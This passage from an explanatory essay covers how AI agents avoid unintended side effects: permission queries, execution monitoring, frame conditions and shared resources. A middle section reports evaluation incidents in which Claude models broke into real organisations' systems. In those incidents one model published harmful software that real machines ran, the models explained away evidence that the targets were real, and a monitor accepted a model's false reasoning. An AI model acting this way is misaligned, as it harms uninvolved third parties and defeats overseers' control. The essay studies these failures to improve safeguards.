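| May I delete the test data? | test data locked, logs free | 10 minutes | 1 minute | 9 minutes |

The agent should ask about the logs.

The new disk matters here because it gives the agent a safe option if the answer is no. A later paper by the same researchers, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, deals with a robot that knows no safe plan at the start. The robot tries to ask as few questions as possible, on average, before it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

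This method rightly lets the user decide what matters. But Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent has a complete model of what its actions do. If neither the agent nor the user knows that an auditor's program reads the old logs, the agent will ask whether it may delete them and the user will say yes. The agent then has permission to delete the logs, but doing so also affects the auditor's program, which neither of them considered.

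*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) drops this assumption. In its example, a robot pushes a box over a rug and dirties the rug because its model doesn't include that effect. The proposed remedies are to alter the surroundings so that the side effect does less harm, and to let the robot learn from the user's feedback, which helps only after the first rug is dirty.

### Watching a plan while it runs

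*Execution monitoring* means comparing the changes a plan predicts with the changes that occur, step by step, while there is still time to stop. PLANEX, which Richard Fikes, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson described in 1972, did part of this for the robot Shakey. Each plan came with a table of the conditions that its remaining steps needed. PLANEX checked these conditions during execution, so it could repeat a step that had failed or skip one that had become unnecessary. It checked only these conditions, so it would have carried on if Shakey had knocked over a vase that no later step needed.

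A monitor that enforces a frame condition also has to check the facts that should stay the same. Suppose the operators plan to move d and b from v1 to another volume, v3, and then delete v1. After the move, they compare:

| Fluent | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| On(d,v3) | true | true |
| On(b,v3) | true | false |
| SiteUp | true | false |

The backup has not arrived, so deleting v1 now would destroy it. PLANEX could have caught this if the plan had listed the backup's new location as a condition for the deletion. The site is also down, perhaps because its settings still refer to v1. No later step needs the site, so only a check on facts that should have stayed the same reveals the outage. The operators can stop here and repair both problems because v1 still exists.

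The comparison is less clear on a live system, where a colleague may have stopped the site for another reason. Agent-Diff avoids this by giving each agent a private copy of the services. On a live system, a log of who made each write can help, but it won't link the agent to changes that other programs made in response to its writes.

None of this helps with a one-step plan such as delete(v1), where a forecast that can block the action must replace monitoring.

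### A boundary in the wrong place

Every method in this section depends on knowing where the permitted area ends. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described tests in which both Anthropic and the firm that had built the tests were wrong about this boundary. Claude models had to break into a fictional machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

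The models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. In one incident, a model published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company that the model had no information about.

The frame rule implies that whatever the models did inside the exercise, everything separate from it would stay the same. That inference was valid, but the assumption that the internet was separate was wrong. Having the model report its own side effects might not have helped, because the model that published the software described the real systems as parts of the exercise.

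The prompts also lacked anything like a modifies clause. They didn't state which systems were in scope or restrict where the models could look. Anthropic thought a clear statement of scope would probably have kept the models off the internet.

Anthropic's longer assessment, published in September 2026, adds a fourth incident that the first review had missed. That review covered about 141,000 test runs, but its list of places to check for damage left out a set of runs that also had internet access. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious.

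In its September assessment, Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation, which had attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty set-up and the models' mistaken belief that they were in a simulation. It now concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to risk harm to complete the task. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was in scope. When researchers reran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the software, stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Stating a limit can therefore influence a model's behaviour, but does not by itself ensure that the model stays within it.

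Monitoring can fail for the same reason as the boundary. When tested on the Mythos 5 incident, one of Anthropic's newer monitors missed it because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A better check is to try to reach an outside address from inside the environment before a test begins, since this doesn't rely on anyone's description of the environment. Anthropic lists careful checks of this kind among the measures that could have revealed the problem sooner.

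### Shared load, money and people

Even when isolation works as intended, it protects only the resources that somebody has named. Volumes v1 and v2 hold separate data, but they may be on the same physical disk. Wiping v2 could keep that disk so busy that requests to d take too long and the website stops answering. The frame rule's conclusion would still be true, since the data on v1 would be intact, but R doesn't cover speed. The operators can limit the slowdown by treating the disk's capacity for reads and writes as a resource and allowing the deletion to use only part of it, such as a tenth.

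Spending can also affect other teams. A test on a private copy of the storage system can't damage the original, but running the copy costs money. If the test shares a budget with another team, an expensive test could leave that team unable to start a server it needs. A spending cap prevents this, but someone has to anticipate the problem and set one.

Effects that depend on how people react are harder to limit. The copied services in Agent-Diff leave out notifications, which Pysklo and colleagues consider irrelevant to their evaluation. An agent that moves a meeting therefore gets the same score whether the change alerts nobody or 50 people. The collateral damage study records whether outsiders could see a write, but doesn't estimate what they might do in response.

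Suppose the operators delete v2, as approved, and the storage system sends its usual notice that a volume was deleted. An engineer misreads the notice, thinks v1 was deleted, and restores last month's copy of d over the live database. The plan wrote only to v2, so it passes every check on its writes, but the company has lost a month of data. The operators could have made the notice clearer or warned the engineer beforehand, but no permission setting on v2 would have stopped the engineer from overwriting d.
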